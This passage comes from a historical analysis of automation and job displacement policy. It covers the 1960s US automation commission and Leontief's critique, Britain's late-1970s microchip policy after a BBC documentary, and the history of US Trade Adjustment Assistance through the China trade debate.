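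The hearing record also contains a count of displaced workers, which officials usually said was impossible to produce. Senator Jennings Randolph of West Virginia asked the Budget Bureau how many federal employees computers would displace in the 1965 fiscal year. Within weeks the agencies reported 4,141, or about one in 540 federal employees. The bureau's director expected nearly all of them to get other government jobs. The count left out people the agencies would have hired if they hadn't used computers, but it gave senators a figure to use. No law required private employers to report anything similar.

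### The members and their instructions

Johnson signed Public Law 88-444 on 19 August 1964. It required the commission to assess the pace of technological change, predict which jobs and places would suffer over the next ten years, and recommend ways to share the costs and help displaced workers. The commission also had to examine how technology could meet needs such as housing and transport. Hodges was keen on this more positive side of the work and wanted the members to look for barriers to new technology. He suspected that some firms were losing jobs because they had failed to modernise.

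Howard Bowen, an economist who ran the University of Iowa, chaired the commission. The other academics were the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell and Benjamin Aaron, a specialist in labour law. Three members came from the unions: Walter Reuther of the car workers, Joseph Beirne of the communications workers and Albert Hayes, a former president of the machinists. Four ran large companies: Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments, Edwin Land of Polaroid, Philip Sporn of American Electric Power and Thomas Watson of IBM, who replaced a member who had died. The remaining three were Whitney Young of the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation; Anna Rosenberg Hoffman, who ran a consulting firm; and Robert Ryan, who headed a development corporation in Pennsylvania.

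Solow, a member of the commission, had worked for Walter Heller's Council of Economic Advisers. Neither Charles Killingsworth nor any other leading economist who held the structural view was a member, though Garth Mangum, who ran the commission's staff, favoured training. The members met for two days a month.

### How fast was technology changing?

*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, rejected both the idea that productivity would soon grow so high that paid work became obsolete and the complacent view that technology caused no serious problems.

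The commission's main evidence was output per man-hour. In the private economy it had grown by about 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War, and by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965. Output per hour doubles in 36 years if it grows at 2% a year, and in 24 years if it grows at 3%. Much of this considerable acceleration took place on farms. Without agriculture, the rate had risen only from 2% to 2.5%.

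The members also asked how long inventions took to reach the market. Frank Lynn studied 20 major innovations for them and found that the average time from a basic discovery to a commercial product had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 years after 1945. Edwin Mansfield studied 12 innovations in four industries and also found a lag of about 14 years, followed by a further 1 to 15 years before half the firms in an industry had copied the leader. The members admitted that so few cases were not conclusive. But they reasonably inferred that any invention likely to matter much by 1975 was probably already on sale or close to it, which made a sudden revolution within ten years unlikely but did not rule one out by 1995.

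### The arithmetic of full employment

The members calculated how fast the economy had to grow to stop unemployment from rising. They expected output per man-hour to grow by 2.8% a year in the whole economy and the labour force by 1.9%, while average hours fell by 0.3% or 0.4%. Output therefore had to grow by more than 4% a year, but the United States had seldom sustained more than 3.5%.

Suppose 70 million people each produce $10,000 a year, for a total of $700 billion, roughly the size of the American economy in 1964. A year later each produces 2.5% more, or $10,250, after allowing for shorter hours. The labour force has also grown, so 71.33 million people need jobs to keep the same share in work. To employ them all, customers have to spend about $731 billion, 4.4% more than before. If spending rises by only 3.5%, to $724.5 billion, employers need about 70.7 million people, and about 650,000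 are left without work. In practice unemployment would rise by less, because firms would cut hours first.

Applying the same method to 1953–1960, the commission found that growth of 2.4% a year had been too slow to keep unemployment from rising, and that an extra 0.4 percentage points a year would have been enough. The members blamed "passive public policy" for the high unemployment that had led Congress to appoint them.

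However, the arithmetic alone cannot show which cause to blame. The members acknowledged that unemployment would also have risen less if productivity had grown more slowly. They blamed weak demand because the government could raise spending, whereas they thought holding productivity down would be self-defeating. This is a good reason to choose one remedy over another, but it does not prove that machines played no part.

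The commission's better evidence came from the recovery. The commission compared the labour market to a queue. Employers hire from the front, and people who have little education or face discrimination from employers stand at the back. When demand rises, employers have to hire from further back. In 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among workers with no more than eight years of schooling, but only from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. If machines had made the least educated workers unemployable, those workers should have gained little from the boom.

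The members concluded that total demand determines how many people are unemployed and for how long, while technology helps determine which people are unemployed. They wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", but they did not regard displacement as minor. An average of 3.9 million people were unemployed at any one time in 1964, but 14.1 million were out of work at some point in the year, and between a third and a half of those had lost their jobs permanently or indefinitely.

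### What they recommended and what became of it

The commission's members thought that strong demand would provide jobs for people with reasonable skills. For those who still could not find work, they wanted the government to be the employer of last resort, in hospitals, schools, parks and similar places. They proposed spending $2 billion, about 1.5% of the federal budget, on the first 500,000 jobs. They also proposed an adequate minimum income for people who could not work.

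| Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| Unemployment of 3.5% or less by early 1967 | The rate averaged 3.8% in 1967 and fell below 3.5% in late 1968 |
| 500,000 public service jobs at first, and more over five years | The Senate rejected a jobs plan in 1967. Congress paid for about 150,000 temporary jobs from 1971 and a larger programme from 1973, which ended in the early 1980s |
| An income floor, perhaps through a negative income tax | Federal trials began in 1968. President Nixon's version passed the House in 1970 and died in the Senate |
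| Better unemployment benefits, with federal standards | The two houses could not agree on a bill in 1966. In 1970 Congress provided longer benefits when unemployment was high |
| Two years of free public education after high school | Congress never adopted it, though community colleges multiplied |
| A national computer system to match people with jobs | The Labor Department began setting up computerised local job banks in 1968 |
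| Federal control of the state employment services | The states kept control |
| Permanent help with the cost of moving to a new job | Trials ended without a general programme |
| Regional development led by the Federal Reserve banks | Congress did not act on it |
| A study of insurance for workers' pensions | Congress created a federal pension insurer in 1974 |

The negative income tax was the most radical of these ideas. Under existing welfare rules, a family generally lost a dollar of benefit for each dollar it earned, so it gained nothing from a part-time job. A negative income tax would reduce the payment by only part of what the family earned. If a family of five owed no income tax on its first $3,700 and earned only $500, it would have $3,200 of unused allowances. In the cheapest version, the Treasury would pay it 14% of that, or $448. This version would cost about $2 billion a year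 but would leave the family very poor. More generous versions would cost over $20 billion. The members asked Congress only to study the idea and, if it proved feasible, to introduce it in stages.

An obvious disaster strengthened the case for the pension proposal. In December 1963 Studebaker closed its car plant in South Bend, Indiana, one of the towns that had worried Congress in 1955, and thousands of workers lost most or all of their pensions. They could name the date, the company and the amount they had lost. Even so, Congress took more than ten years to pass the law.

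### Disagreements among the members

All 14 members signed the report, but the union leaders thought it was too mild. In a comment that Hoffman and Young joined, they regretted its lack of urgency and wrote that the remaining obstacles were political. They said the country acted quickly only when it faced a military challenge. With support from Bell and Young, they also called for Western European-style national economic planning, which would set shared targets without compelling firms to follow them.

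Sporn and Haggerty objected that their colleagues had said too little about the benefits of technology. Sporn also opposed a proposed citizens' body to discuss national goals, which he considered a threat to free debate. Nobody dissented from the main finding on unemployment. Reuther, who had warned of mass unemployment in 1955, now agreed that the economy could cope with the next decade's technology.

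Watson took part in the discussions but dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers, such as the job-matching system, because IBM made and sold them. He did not dissociate himself from the finding that technology had not caused the general rise in unemployment, although IBM had an interest in that too. The finding probably did not depend on him, since three union leaders also accepted it.

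### Leontief's horses

Wassily Leontief, a Harvard economist who later won the Nobel prize, reviewed the commission's report in The New York Review of Books of 15 December 1966. He thought its recommendations imaginative but its diagnosis circular, because it assumed that unemployment could only come from too little government stimulus, which made more stimulus the remedy by definition. He also complained that the commission's members had carefully avoided the term "technological unemployment". They had in fact used it in their second chapter, but had given little space to the possibility that such unemployment might become permanent.

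To show how it could, Leontief imagined a "National (Horse) Commission" sitting in 1907. The number of American horses had long been rising. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Labor in the Second Machine Age*, report that the number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, despite the railways and the telegraph. The commission's staff would have extended the trend and worked out how much spending had to grow to keep every horse employed. Then cars, trucks and tractors arrived. As farms replaced their horses, output per remaining horse soared, which might have seemed to justify giving each horse more oats. Leontief wrote that no amount of deficit spending could have saved the horses.

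The story shows that the commission's arithmetic left out a condition: more spending creates jobs for people only if people are still needed to make what it buys. If a machine can do the extra work more cheaply, the money goes to the machine's owner. Leontief, who noted that horses would have prospered if they had owned stocks and bonds, therefore thought the real issue was how to divide national income between workers and the owners of capital.

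For the period the commission studied, its defenders have a good reply to the comparison between workers and horses. Horses mostly pulled things, whereas a farm worker could become a clerk or a nurse. People can also vote for a share of what machines produce, and Leontief himself did not think they would accept the horses' fate. Most importantly, the commission had to look only ten years ahead, and the machines of 1966 could do few of the jobs people did. The United States then had fewer than 20,000 computers. Total employment rose by about 12 million from 1966 to 1973, and average pay still rose faster than prices.

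None of this disproves Leontief's warning about a later, more capable machine, and the usual statistics might not reveal its arrival. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief 1979), based on testimony to Congress, uses the example of telephone operators. The number of calls per operator keeps rising as automatic equipment takes over, until one operator remains, and becomes infinite when she leaves. Productivity can therefore be high in an occupation that is about to disappear. Employment and pay across many occupations would be a better guide to whether such a machine has arrived.

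Heilbroner objected to the commission's optimism for a different reason. He thought people might eventually have enough. Akst describes Heilbroner's argument with Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist who expected the average family to earn $28,000 a year in 1966 dollars soon after 2000. Heilbroner doubted that demand could keep growing at that level of income. Simon answered that people could think of reasonable ways to spend the money. Simon was right about spending, but incomes grew much more slowly than he predicted.

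Another of Leontief's complaints proved right within a few years. He asked how the government could stop extra spending from simply raising wages and prices, and pointed out that unions were already winning raises far above the government's 3.2% guideline. The commission's members had said little about this. By 1975 the country had both high unemployment and high inflation, and spending more to reduce unemployment risked making inflation worse.

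### How attention moved on

Unemployment was 5.1% when Congress created the commission and 4.0% when it finished writing. Military orders for Vietnam were still pushing unemployment down, and economists had begun to worry about inflation and labour shortages. Bowen wrote in his introduction that the issues were as urgent as a year earlier, but The American Interest describes the debate as ending almost in an instant, as the war, civil rights and other issues took over. The riot in the Watts district of Los Angeles in August 1965 had also drawn attention to Black unemployment as a problem of race and poverty. By 1972 the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth*, which warned that industry was exhausting the planet, had made overproduction seem a worse problem than a shortage of jobs.

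Kingdon's emphasis on indicators fits this case better than Anthony Downs's view that the public loses interest in a problem once people learn what it would cost to solve. Hardly anyone had argued about the cost of the commission's plans before attention moved on. High unemployment had made automation a national issue, and the issue faded because unemployment fell, although the national rate had never measured how miners or farm workers were doing. Johnson's poverty programme also gave officials a way to describe many of the same people as poor or "hard-core unemployed", without mentioning machines.

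Neglecting the issue did harm. Factories cut many jobs in the recession of 1973–75, and The American Interest argues that automation then began to do serious damage to industry while politicians blamed Japan. The commission had proposed a permanent body to monitor such social changes, but Congress did not create one.

### The forecast for 1975

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 1975 employment for the commission, assuming that the government would keep unemployment at 3%. The table compares its projections, in millions of employees, with the payroll statistics it later published.

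| Industry | 1964 | Projected for 1975 | Actual in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outside farming | 58.2 | 75.9 | 76.9 |
| Manufacturing | 17.3 | 19.7 | 18.3 |
| Construction | 3.1 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Mining | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 12.1 | 16.2 | 17.1 |
| Services | 8.6 | 12.3 | 13.9 |
| Government | 9.6 | 14.8 | 14.7 |

The total was within 2% of the forecast, and the shift towards services and government was much as expected. Manufacturing employment had passed 20 million in 1973, before the recession. Mining employment was higher than forecast because the oil crisis revived demand for coal. The number of unskilled labouring jobs, which the Bureau had predicted would hold steady, rose slightly. Anyone who had expected machines to eliminate most work by 1975 was badly wrong.

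Yet unemployment in 1975 averaged 8.5%, nearly three times the assumed rate. The economy was in a deep recession. The labour force had also grown faster than expected, as more women took jobs and the post-war generation reached working age. The commission's members had written that if unemployment crept up again, public policy would be at fault, not technology. They were probably right about technology, but they were too confident that governments could keep demand at the right level.

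### The people behind the total

The economics blog Conversable Economist describes the fears of the early 1960s as unfounded in retrospect. That is fair as a judgment about total employment, but less fair to the people who had already lost their jobs. The commission's figures show how many there were.

Wirtz told senators that employment in soft-coal mining fell from 436,100 in 1948 to 127,600 in 1963. In his introduction to the report, Bowen called Appalachia "evidence of our failure to cope" with such losses. Farming lost about eleven times as many workers as coal mining. Farm employment fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, because output per hour rose by 5.7% a year while farm output rose by only 1.4%. Many of those who left had some education and found better work. The commission's members wrote that others exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto.

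Black workers were especially exposed to job losses from technology. Machines such as the cotton picker pushed many of them off southern farms, and they reached the cities when factories were hiring fewer unskilled people. In 1964 unemployment was 9.8% among non-white workers, most of whom were Black, and 4.6% among white workers. The boom helped both groups, and by 1969 the rates were 6.4% and 3.1%. The non-white rate had fallen by more percentage points, which fits the commission's picture of a queue, but it was still about twice the white rate, as it had been in 1964.

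The commission's members warned that if non-white workers kept moving into better occupations only at the recent pace, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be two and a half times the national rate. The actual ratio was about 1.6, partly because the recession also put many white workers out of work. But the ratio had been only about 1.8 in 1973, before the recession, probably in part because the Civil Rights Act had opened more occupations to Black workers.

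Over a longer period, less educated men did badly. Akst cites an estimate by the economists Michael Greenstone and Adam Looney that median earnings for men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28% after inflation between 1969 and 2009, and by 66% for those who had not finished high school. These figures overstate the effect of machines, because they end in a severe recession, trade also played a part, and men without a diploma were a much smaller and more disadvantaged group by 2009. Still, the commission's members had expected strong demand and better schooling to protect such workers, and that did not happen over those 40 years.

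The commission did not discount the warnings it examined. Eisenhower had answered the depressed towns with a forecast for the whole economy. The commission gave a reassuring forecast too, but it also explained why some people would need help even if the forecast came true. Johnson and Congress are easier to criticise. In 1964 the Budget Bureau had told senators that "inadequate knowledge" was holding back sound policy. Two years later Johnson and Congress had the knowledge and a costed plan for 500,000 jobs, but they did not carry out the plan. Lower unemployment justified starting with fewer jobs, and the war made money scarce. But the commission had designed the programme for people who would still be out of work in a boom, so the boom was not a good reason to drop it.

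## Microchips and a television documentary in Britain, 1978–1983

By the late 1970s engineers could put a computer's central circuits on a single cheap chip, the microprocessor, and the argument about automation began again. Britain already had about 1.4 million unemployed people. On 31 March 1978 the BBC science series *Horizon* broadcast "Now the Chips are Down", which warned that chips would eliminate millions of jobs and that the government had not noticed. By the end of the year James Callaghan's Labour government had promised nearly £180 million for microelectronics. The Technology, Pedagogy and Education Association says on its website that the broadcast "set a ball rolling in government".

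The dates support only part of that claim. Ministers were already preparing to subsidise chips before the broadcast. The film may well have made them ask what chips would do to jobs, but their answer was to spread the technology faster.

### The programme

The BBC documentary *Now the Chips are Down* (1978) showed a machine that could read aloud, a driverless tractor, and a production line and a warehouse that ran without staff, according to its programme page. A chip costing less than £5 could do the work of a giant computer of a few years earlier. *Computing for the Masses?* (Blyth, 2012), a history of home computing in Britain, quotes the narrator's closing words, which said that the government had been "totally unaware" of the effects the technology would have, and that "the silence is terrifying". The screen then went black, and a live studio discussion followed. The BBC's programme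 index lists Barrie Sherman, research director of the white-collar union ASTMS, among the speakers.

In Connected Histories of the BBC's *Horizon at 50* (2014), the film's producer, Edward Goldwyn, described how he came to write that ending. He said that civil servants working for Gerald Kaufman, an industry minister, had told him they were glad he was making the film because they could not get anybody in government to pay attention. He offered to show Kaufman a rough cut before interviewing him, but Kaufman's press officer refused. If Goldwyn remembered correctly 36 years later, some officials understood the subject well before the broadcast and thought that ministers did not.

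Blyth writes, apparently on Goldwyn's word, that Callaghan's office asked for a copy of the film the same night. The BBC's history, *The Computer Literacy Project 1980*, says only that "rumour has it" the cabinet saw it.

### What was already under way

Callaghan had taken an interest in new technology at least a year earlier. He met 13 scientists at Downing Street in March 1977, according to Times Higher Education's *Cut dole queues, boost innovation*, which uses papers from the National Archives. By one account he also ordered a study of microcomputers in January 1978. On 28 February, a month before the broadcast, junior industry minister Bob Cryer called microelectronics a "priority subject" in a written answer to MPs, printed in Hansard. A working party of the National Economic Development Council (NEDC), where ministers met employers and unions, had it under "urgent discussion".

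On 9 June, ten weeks after the broadcast, Cryer told MPs that he had approved a major chip project by the National Enterprise Board, which held the state's investments in industry. The board put £50 million into a new company, Inmos, to make chips in Britain. Ten weeks is very little time to think of such a company, find people to run it and get it approved, so the plan almost certainly predated the film. In July the industry secretary, Eric Varley, started the Microprocessor Application Project, which paid firms to use chips, with an initial £15 million. Later that month he said that further support would closely follow the working party's recommendations.

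Ministers had done much less about jobs. The February answer concerned investment in the chip industry, and on 15 May the Employment Department was still considering "how best to set about research" into white-collar work. In June Callaghan put the Central Policy Review Staff (CPRS), a small unit that advised the cabinet, in charge of coordinating studies of the social and employment effects, and in July the Employment Department set up a study group. The film could have prompted both steps, since it met the requirement in Birkland's definition of a focusing event that ministers and the public learn of it at the same time.

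The film probably brought the studies forward by some months, but it is hard to credit it with more than that. Callaghan may already have ordered a study in January, and ministers had high unemployment to worry about in any case. *Is a Machine After Your Job?*, a 1979 socialist pamphlet by Chris Harman, quotes a Sunday Times report of 4 June about a "nagging fear" in and around the cabinet that services would not absorb unemployed manufacturing workers. The newspaper blamed chips for at least part of the problem.

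### Studies without a forecast

The CPRS report went to the NEDC on 6 December 1978, together with a joint paper from three cabinet ministers. Harman quotes the report as saying that it was of the "utmost importance" for Britain to gain from the new productivity ahead of its competitors, and that otherwise it would be "a case of the devil taking the hindmost". He thought the report dismissed the threat to jobs too glibly.

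The government's scientific advisers, the Advisory Council for Applied Research and Development, were running two inquiries of their own. That autumn they published a report on the uses of semiconductors, in which they warned that Britain would join the underdeveloped countries if it neglected semiconductors. Varley had said in July that he would wait for this report before making a full statement. The other inquiry, under Sir James Menter, was about employment, and in December its report was still some months away. Callaghan announced the enlarged spending programme without waiting for it, though he did have the CPRS report.

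None of this produced an official jobs forecast. The MP Dafydd Wigley asked how many jobs chips would destroy and create by 1985 and 1990, and which sectors would suffer most. John Golding, a junior employment minister, replied on 11 December that detailed forecasts were impossible, and that the government was "neither complacent nor unduly pessimistic". He was probably right about the forecasts, because nobody knew how quickly firms would buy the machines or what new products people would want.

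However, he applied this standard only to the bad news. In May he had assured another MP that the government would use the new wealth to expand employment in other sectors, and he now warned of mass unemployment if Britain fell behind its competitors. He had no figures for either claim. An official who thinks a loss is too uncertain to measure can still plan for each of several cases, such as 100,000, 500,000 or two million displaced workers. The Employment Department's study group would have been an obvious place to do this, but it had only three members, while the Department of Industry had a new division to promote the use of chips.

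### The Collapse of Work

Sherman and Clive Jenkins, the general secretary of ASTMS, published *The Collapse of Work* in spring 1979. They expected chips to eliminate jobs in offices as well as factories and leave services unable to absorb displaced workers as they had before. They still did not want Britain to reject chips, because they thought unemployment would reach about 5 million by the end of the century if the country adopted them and about 5.5 million if it did not, as foreign firms took its markets.

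On those figures adoption would save half a million jobs, so Jenkins and Sherman agreed with Golding about what industry should do, but they disagreed with him about the 5 million people who would be out of work anyway. In *Chippy*, a review of the book for the Spectator, Paterson (1979) found the remedies familiar. They included compulsory planning agreements between the state and large companies, a social contract (perhaps an international one), and shorter working hours, which unions had been demanding for years.

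Their forecast was much too high. Unemployment rose above 3 million in the 1980s, fell by about half by 1990, rose again in the next recession and was low by 2000. They made the usual mistake of counting the jobs a machine could do and giving too little weight to new jobs. But ministers could have rejected the number and still planned for a smaller one.

The Conservatives were even less worried. A party pamphlet of May 1979, reprinted in Computer Weekly's *Cashing in on the Chips* (1979), called the threat to jobs "a non-problem" and said that automation had always created more jobs than it destroyed. Its author thought the real difficulty was that people had lost the ability to learn new skills. This was a version of the structural view, and it might have been an argument for a large retraining programme.

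### Why the warning led to adoption

Suppose a factory employs 100 people to make mechanical tills, and electronic tills take only 50 people to make. If the factory switches to electronic tills, 50 people will lose their jobs. If it doesn't, shops will buy electronic tills from Japan and all 100 will lose their jobs. A minister who wants to protect jobs should therefore help the factory switch, and the more seriously he takes the warning about chips, the more urgent this seems. Golding's claim that Britain had "no option but to adapt" was sound for industries like this one.

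The argument is weaker for a typist or a shop assistant, whose employer had little foreign competition in 1978. It also does not justify refusing help to the 50 people who leave the till factory. Golding said new wealth would give the government "opportunities for dealing with" transitional problems, so he accepted in principle that some of the gains might go to the losers. He did not say how much they would get or when.

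Adoption also had few opponents. Employers got grants, and Eric Hammond, an official of the electricians' union, chaired the working party that asked for them. The government also supported a Trades Union Congress campaign to tell its members about microelectronics. Harman objected that Japan was spending £500 million, France £300 million and Germany £250 million, so Britain was unlikely to get ahead by doing the same. He was right, though a country might still have to spend money to avoid falling further behind.

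Harman lists the main sums that Callaghan's government promised.

| Scheme | Money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Inmos | £50 million | A new company to make chips |
| Microelectronics industry support | £70 million | Help for private firms making chips |
| Microprocessor Application Project | £55 million | Help for firms using chips |
| Schools | £4 million | Lessons in microelectronics |

These add up to £179 million. The Financial Times, which Harman cites, put the government's total commitment at more than £400 million. About £10 million of the applications money was for training courses and publicity, including workshops for 3,000 senior managers. None of the four schemes paid anything to people who had lost their jobs. In April 1979 the MP Renée Short asked for television advertisements about how microelectronics would affect jobs. Alan Williams, an industry minister, refused because it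 was impractical to predict the effects in each firm or sector.

France took much the same course. In 1976 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing commissioned a report on computers and society from two senior finance officials, Simon Nora and Alain Minc, who delivered it in January 1978. Unlike the British government, they put a number on the threat, estimating that computers could eliminate about 30% of jobs in banking and insurance within ten years. They still wanted France to adopt computers quickly, because it needed exports and they feared dependence on IBM. The best-known result was Minitel, a national network of small terminals connected to the telephone. A numerical forecast of job losses therefore did not rule out a policy of enablement, which also dominated parliamentary discussion of AI in the 2020s.

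### Computers for schools and living rooms

Margaret Thatcher became prime minister in May 1979. Her industry secretary, Sir Keith Joseph, disliked subsidies. That summer he and others reviewed the chip programmes in a series of minutes listed in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Industrial policy* (2010). The government kept the programmes, but funding was slow. By January 1980 the government had committed £16.7 million to applications and £10 million to factories able to make microprocessors.

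The new government was more enthusiastic about teaching people to use computers. The Manpower Services Commission, which ran national training policy, gave the BBC £10,000 to study what other countries were doing. Two BBC producers wrote a report, and every MP received a copy. This led to the Computer Literacy Project, which began in January 1982 with a television series and a computer, the BBC Micro, built by Acorn of Cambridge. Blyth reports that the series reached 16% of adults. By the BBC's count, about 160,000 people took a linked programming course, and hardly any dropped out. The government also paid part of the cost of a computer for each secondary school, and later for primary schools. A separate programme for teacher training and software had £1.2 million in its first year.

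These schemes taught many children to program, as their designers wanted, but were of little use to a laid-off press operator. The cheaper model of the BBC Micro soon cost £299, about three months of unemployment benefit for a single person. *The mis-information society* (Robins and Webster, 1983) describes the government's 1982 publicity campaign, which asked people whether the revolution had "started without you". By then about 3 million people were unemployed.

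### What happened to jobs

Unemployment in Britain rose from a little over 5% in 1979 to more than 11% in 1983. Manufacturing was hit hardest. Its workforce fell by roughly 24% over the same period, from about 7.2 million to 5.5 million.

The government had also begun a severe attempt to reduce inflation, so the timing alone doesn't show that Goldwyn was right. It raised interest rates to 17% in November 1979. High interest rates and North Sea oil pushed up the pound, which made British goods expensive abroad and imports cheap at home. The world economy then went into recession too. Hansard's *Information Technology* (1980) records a debate in which a minister tied the government's technology policy to firm control of money and cuts in public spending. The government was helping firms to buy chips while its monetary policy was closing many of their factories.

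Manufacturing output was about 12% lower in 1983 than in 1979. If output per worker had stayed the same, this would have eliminated about 870,000 jobs, roughly half of the number lost. The other half went because each remaining worker produced about 15% more. This increase need not have come from new machines, because closing inefficient factories also raises average output per worker, and many of Britain's least efficient plants closed in these years. Suppose two factories employ 100 people each, and one makes 100 washing machines a week while the other makes 60. Average weekly output is 0.8 washing machines per worker. If the less efficient factory closes, the average rises to 1.0, a gain of 25% without any new technology.

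The best direct evidence comes from a survey of factory managers by the Policy Studies Institute, a research body in London. It estimated that microelectronics caused a net loss of about 34,000 jobs between 1981 and 1983, or about 5% of the manufacturing jobs lost in those two years. The estimate leaves out offices, and firms that closed because a foreign rival had better electronics, so the true effect was probably larger. But it would have to be several times larger to make chips the main cause of the job losses. Banking and insurance, where Jenkins and Sherman expected heavy losses, kept hiring.

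Ministers were therefore right to doubt that chips would soon cause mass unemployment. But they also discounted the smaller warning that some people would lose their jobs to chips and need help. The £55 million for applications would have given 34,000 people about £1,600 each, or three months' pay for a factory worker. Deciding who qualified would have been difficult, since managers could estimate the total number of jobs lost to chips more easily than they could say why a particular person had lost theirs. Better benefits for all the unemployed would have avoided that problem. Displaced workers could already claim unemployment benefit, and those with enough service got redundancy pay under a 1965 law. But in January 1982, the month the BBC launched its computer series, the government abolished the supplement that had linked unemployment benefit to a worker's previous earnings.

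## Trade shocks from 1962 to the 2020s

In 1962, the same year it passed the training act, Congress set up a programme of money and retraining for people who lost their jobs because the government had cut tariffs. It has never promised anything comparable to people displaced by machines, although a shoemaker loses the same wages whether the cause is imports or a machine. The trade benefits were hard to get. When imports from China surged after 2000, the programme provided hardly any of the extra public money that reached the affected towns, and economists took about ten years to measure the damage.

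### Why Kennedy offered compensation

The idea came partly from the unions. *Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) and Its Role in U.S. Trade Policy* (Hornbeck and Rover, 2011), a history written for Congress, describes a plan that David McDonald, the steelworkers' president, put to a federal commission on trade in 1953. He argued that the government had a special duty to people whose unemployment it had caused, for instance by lowering a tariff. The commission rejected the plan as too narrow because it would have helped only people hurt by tariff cuts. Senator John F. Kennedy introduced a similar bill in 1954, but Congress did not act on it.

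As president, Kennedy could use the idea to reduce opposition to tariff cuts. He wanted authority to cut tariffs deeply in negotiations with the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, and congressmen from textile and shoe districts had good reason to vote against him. The government had previously dealt with such opposition partly through an "escape clause", which let it put a tariff back temporarily if imports injured an industry. But each use undid part of a trade agreement and risked retaliation from other countries. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, the tariff would stay low, and workers who lost their jobs to imports would get larger and longer-lasting unemployment benefits, retraining and help with moving costs. Unions supported the deal, and it became law in October 1962.

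House Republicans objected to treating these workers better than other unemployed people. They had a point about fairness, and the best answer to them was political. Kennedy had to offer these workers something because they could press Congress to block tariff cuts, while workers who feared losing their jobs to new machines had nothing in Congress to block.

### A test that no worker passed

To get help, workers had to petition the Tariff Commission, which investigated imports. The law required them to show that imports of a competing product were rising, that tariff cuts were the major cause of the rise, and that the rise was the major cause of their job losses. A major cause meant one more important than all the others combined.

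The test could pass one group of workers and reject another whose job losses owed more to tariff cuts. Suppose tariff cuts account for 60% of the rise in imports of work boots, and imports account for 60% of the job losses at a boot factory. The workers pass, although the tariff cuts caused only 36% of their losses (0.6 × 0.6). At a sandal factory, imports account for 90% of the losses, but tariff cuts account for only 45% of the rise in imports, because foreign sandal makers have also become more efficient. These workers fail the test and get nothing, although the tariff cuts caused about 41% of their losses.

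Nobody could measure such shares precisely, so the petitioners usually lost. According to Hornbeck and Rover, the Tariff Commission received six petitions from workers between 1963 and 1969, and none led to assistance. The first approvals came late in 1969. A petition took months and was expensive to prepare, which probably explains why there were so few.

The threshold for proof was far too high for a benefit of this kind, although Congress had some reason to ask for proof, since it had justified the programme as compensation for harm done by the government. Wrongly refusing a claim broke the promise that had won the unions' support, whereas wrongly approving one meant spending a few thousand dollars on someone who was unemployed anyway. By 1972 the leaders of the AFL-CIO had turned against both the programme and freer trade.

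### Looser rules and a surge in claims

President Nixon's trade bill would have severely weakened the programme, but Congress repaired the programme instead. The Trade Act of 1974 required only that imports had "contributed importantly" to the job losses, and workers no longer had to connect the imports to a tariff cut. The Labor Department took over the decisions and had 60 days to make each one.

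In 1980 a recession and competition from Japanese cars led to huge layoffs in the car industry. Annual spending on the programme jumped to roughly $1.6 billion. Many recipients were on temporary layoff and later went back to their old employers. Congress's auditors questioned whether the programme was helping people change jobs or merely paying them extra benefits. Even President Carter, who generally supported it, worried about the cost. In 1981 Congress and the Reagan administration cut $2.6 billion from its budget and tightened the rules, and by 1982 spending was down to about $100 million.

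The strict test had shut out people with good claims, and the looser one admitted many who would soon be back at work. Both tests were based on the cause of the layoff. A rule based on how long someone had been out of work, or how much pay they had lost, would have identified people in need more accurately.

Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush tried to abolish the programme. It survived because later presidents needed votes for trade agreements, as Kennedy had.

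| Year | What Congress changed |
|---|---|
| 1993 | Added a separate programme for workers hurt by trade with Mexico and Canada |
| 2002 | Merged the two programmes, and added suppliers' workers, a tax credit for health insurance and wage top-ups for older workers who took lower-paid jobs |
| 2009 | Admitted service workers and raised the benefits |
| 2011 | Cut back some of the 2009 benefits, as part of a deal on three trade agreements |
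| 2015 | Extended the programme to June 2021, with rules for closing it after that |

The evidence on whether the programme helped people is mixed. A 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department found that participants were still earning less after four years than similar unemployed workers who had not taken part. Long courses had kept many of them out of work in the meantime. The economist Benjamin Hyman, however, estimated that workers who got help earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years. He compared workers whose petitions went to lenient Labor Department investigators with workers whose petitions went to strict ones. Because workers could not choose their investigator, his comparison is less likely to confuse the effect of the programme with the disadvantages its participants already had.

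### What officials expected from China

In 2000 Congress had to decide whether to grant China permanent normal trade relations. Chinese goods already entered at normal tariff rates, but the president had to renew those rates every year, and Congress could object. Permanent status would keep the rates the same but remove the risk of a sudden steep increase. It would also let American firms benefit when China cut its own tariffs to join the World Trade Organization (WTO).

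The main official forecast was the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Assessment of the Economic Effects on the United States of China's Accession* (1999). The agency, formerly the Tariff Commission, had prepared it in confidence for the president's trade negotiator, and at first the public could read only the executive summary. The *Assessment* estimated that American exports to China would rise by 10.1% and imports from China by 6.9%. Because the United States already imported six times as much from China as it exported there, exports would rise by only $2.7 billion and imports by $4.4 billion, increasing the trade deficit with China.

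Scott pointed this out in *The High Cost of the China-WTO Deal*, which the union-backed Economic Policy Institute published in February 2000. President Clinton was calling the agreement a "win-win", and Kenneth Lieberthal, a White House adviser on Asia, had said of the deficit that "over time clearly it will shrink". Scott projected that if trade kept growing each year at the commission's percentages, the deficit with China would almost double to $131 billion by 2010 and the United States would lose a net 817,000 jobs.

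Scott's method was poor. He treated the commission's estimate of a one-off effect as a yearly growth rate, and he counted every dollar of imports as a dollar that American factories would otherwise have earned. Yet his forecast for the deficit was much too low, as the deficit reached about $273 billion in 2010. Consultants on a study commissioned by the American textile industry expected China's share of American clothing imports to rise from 9% to more than 30% once import quotas ended, according to the trade magazine Textile World. The quotas ended in 2005, and China's share passed 30% within a few years.

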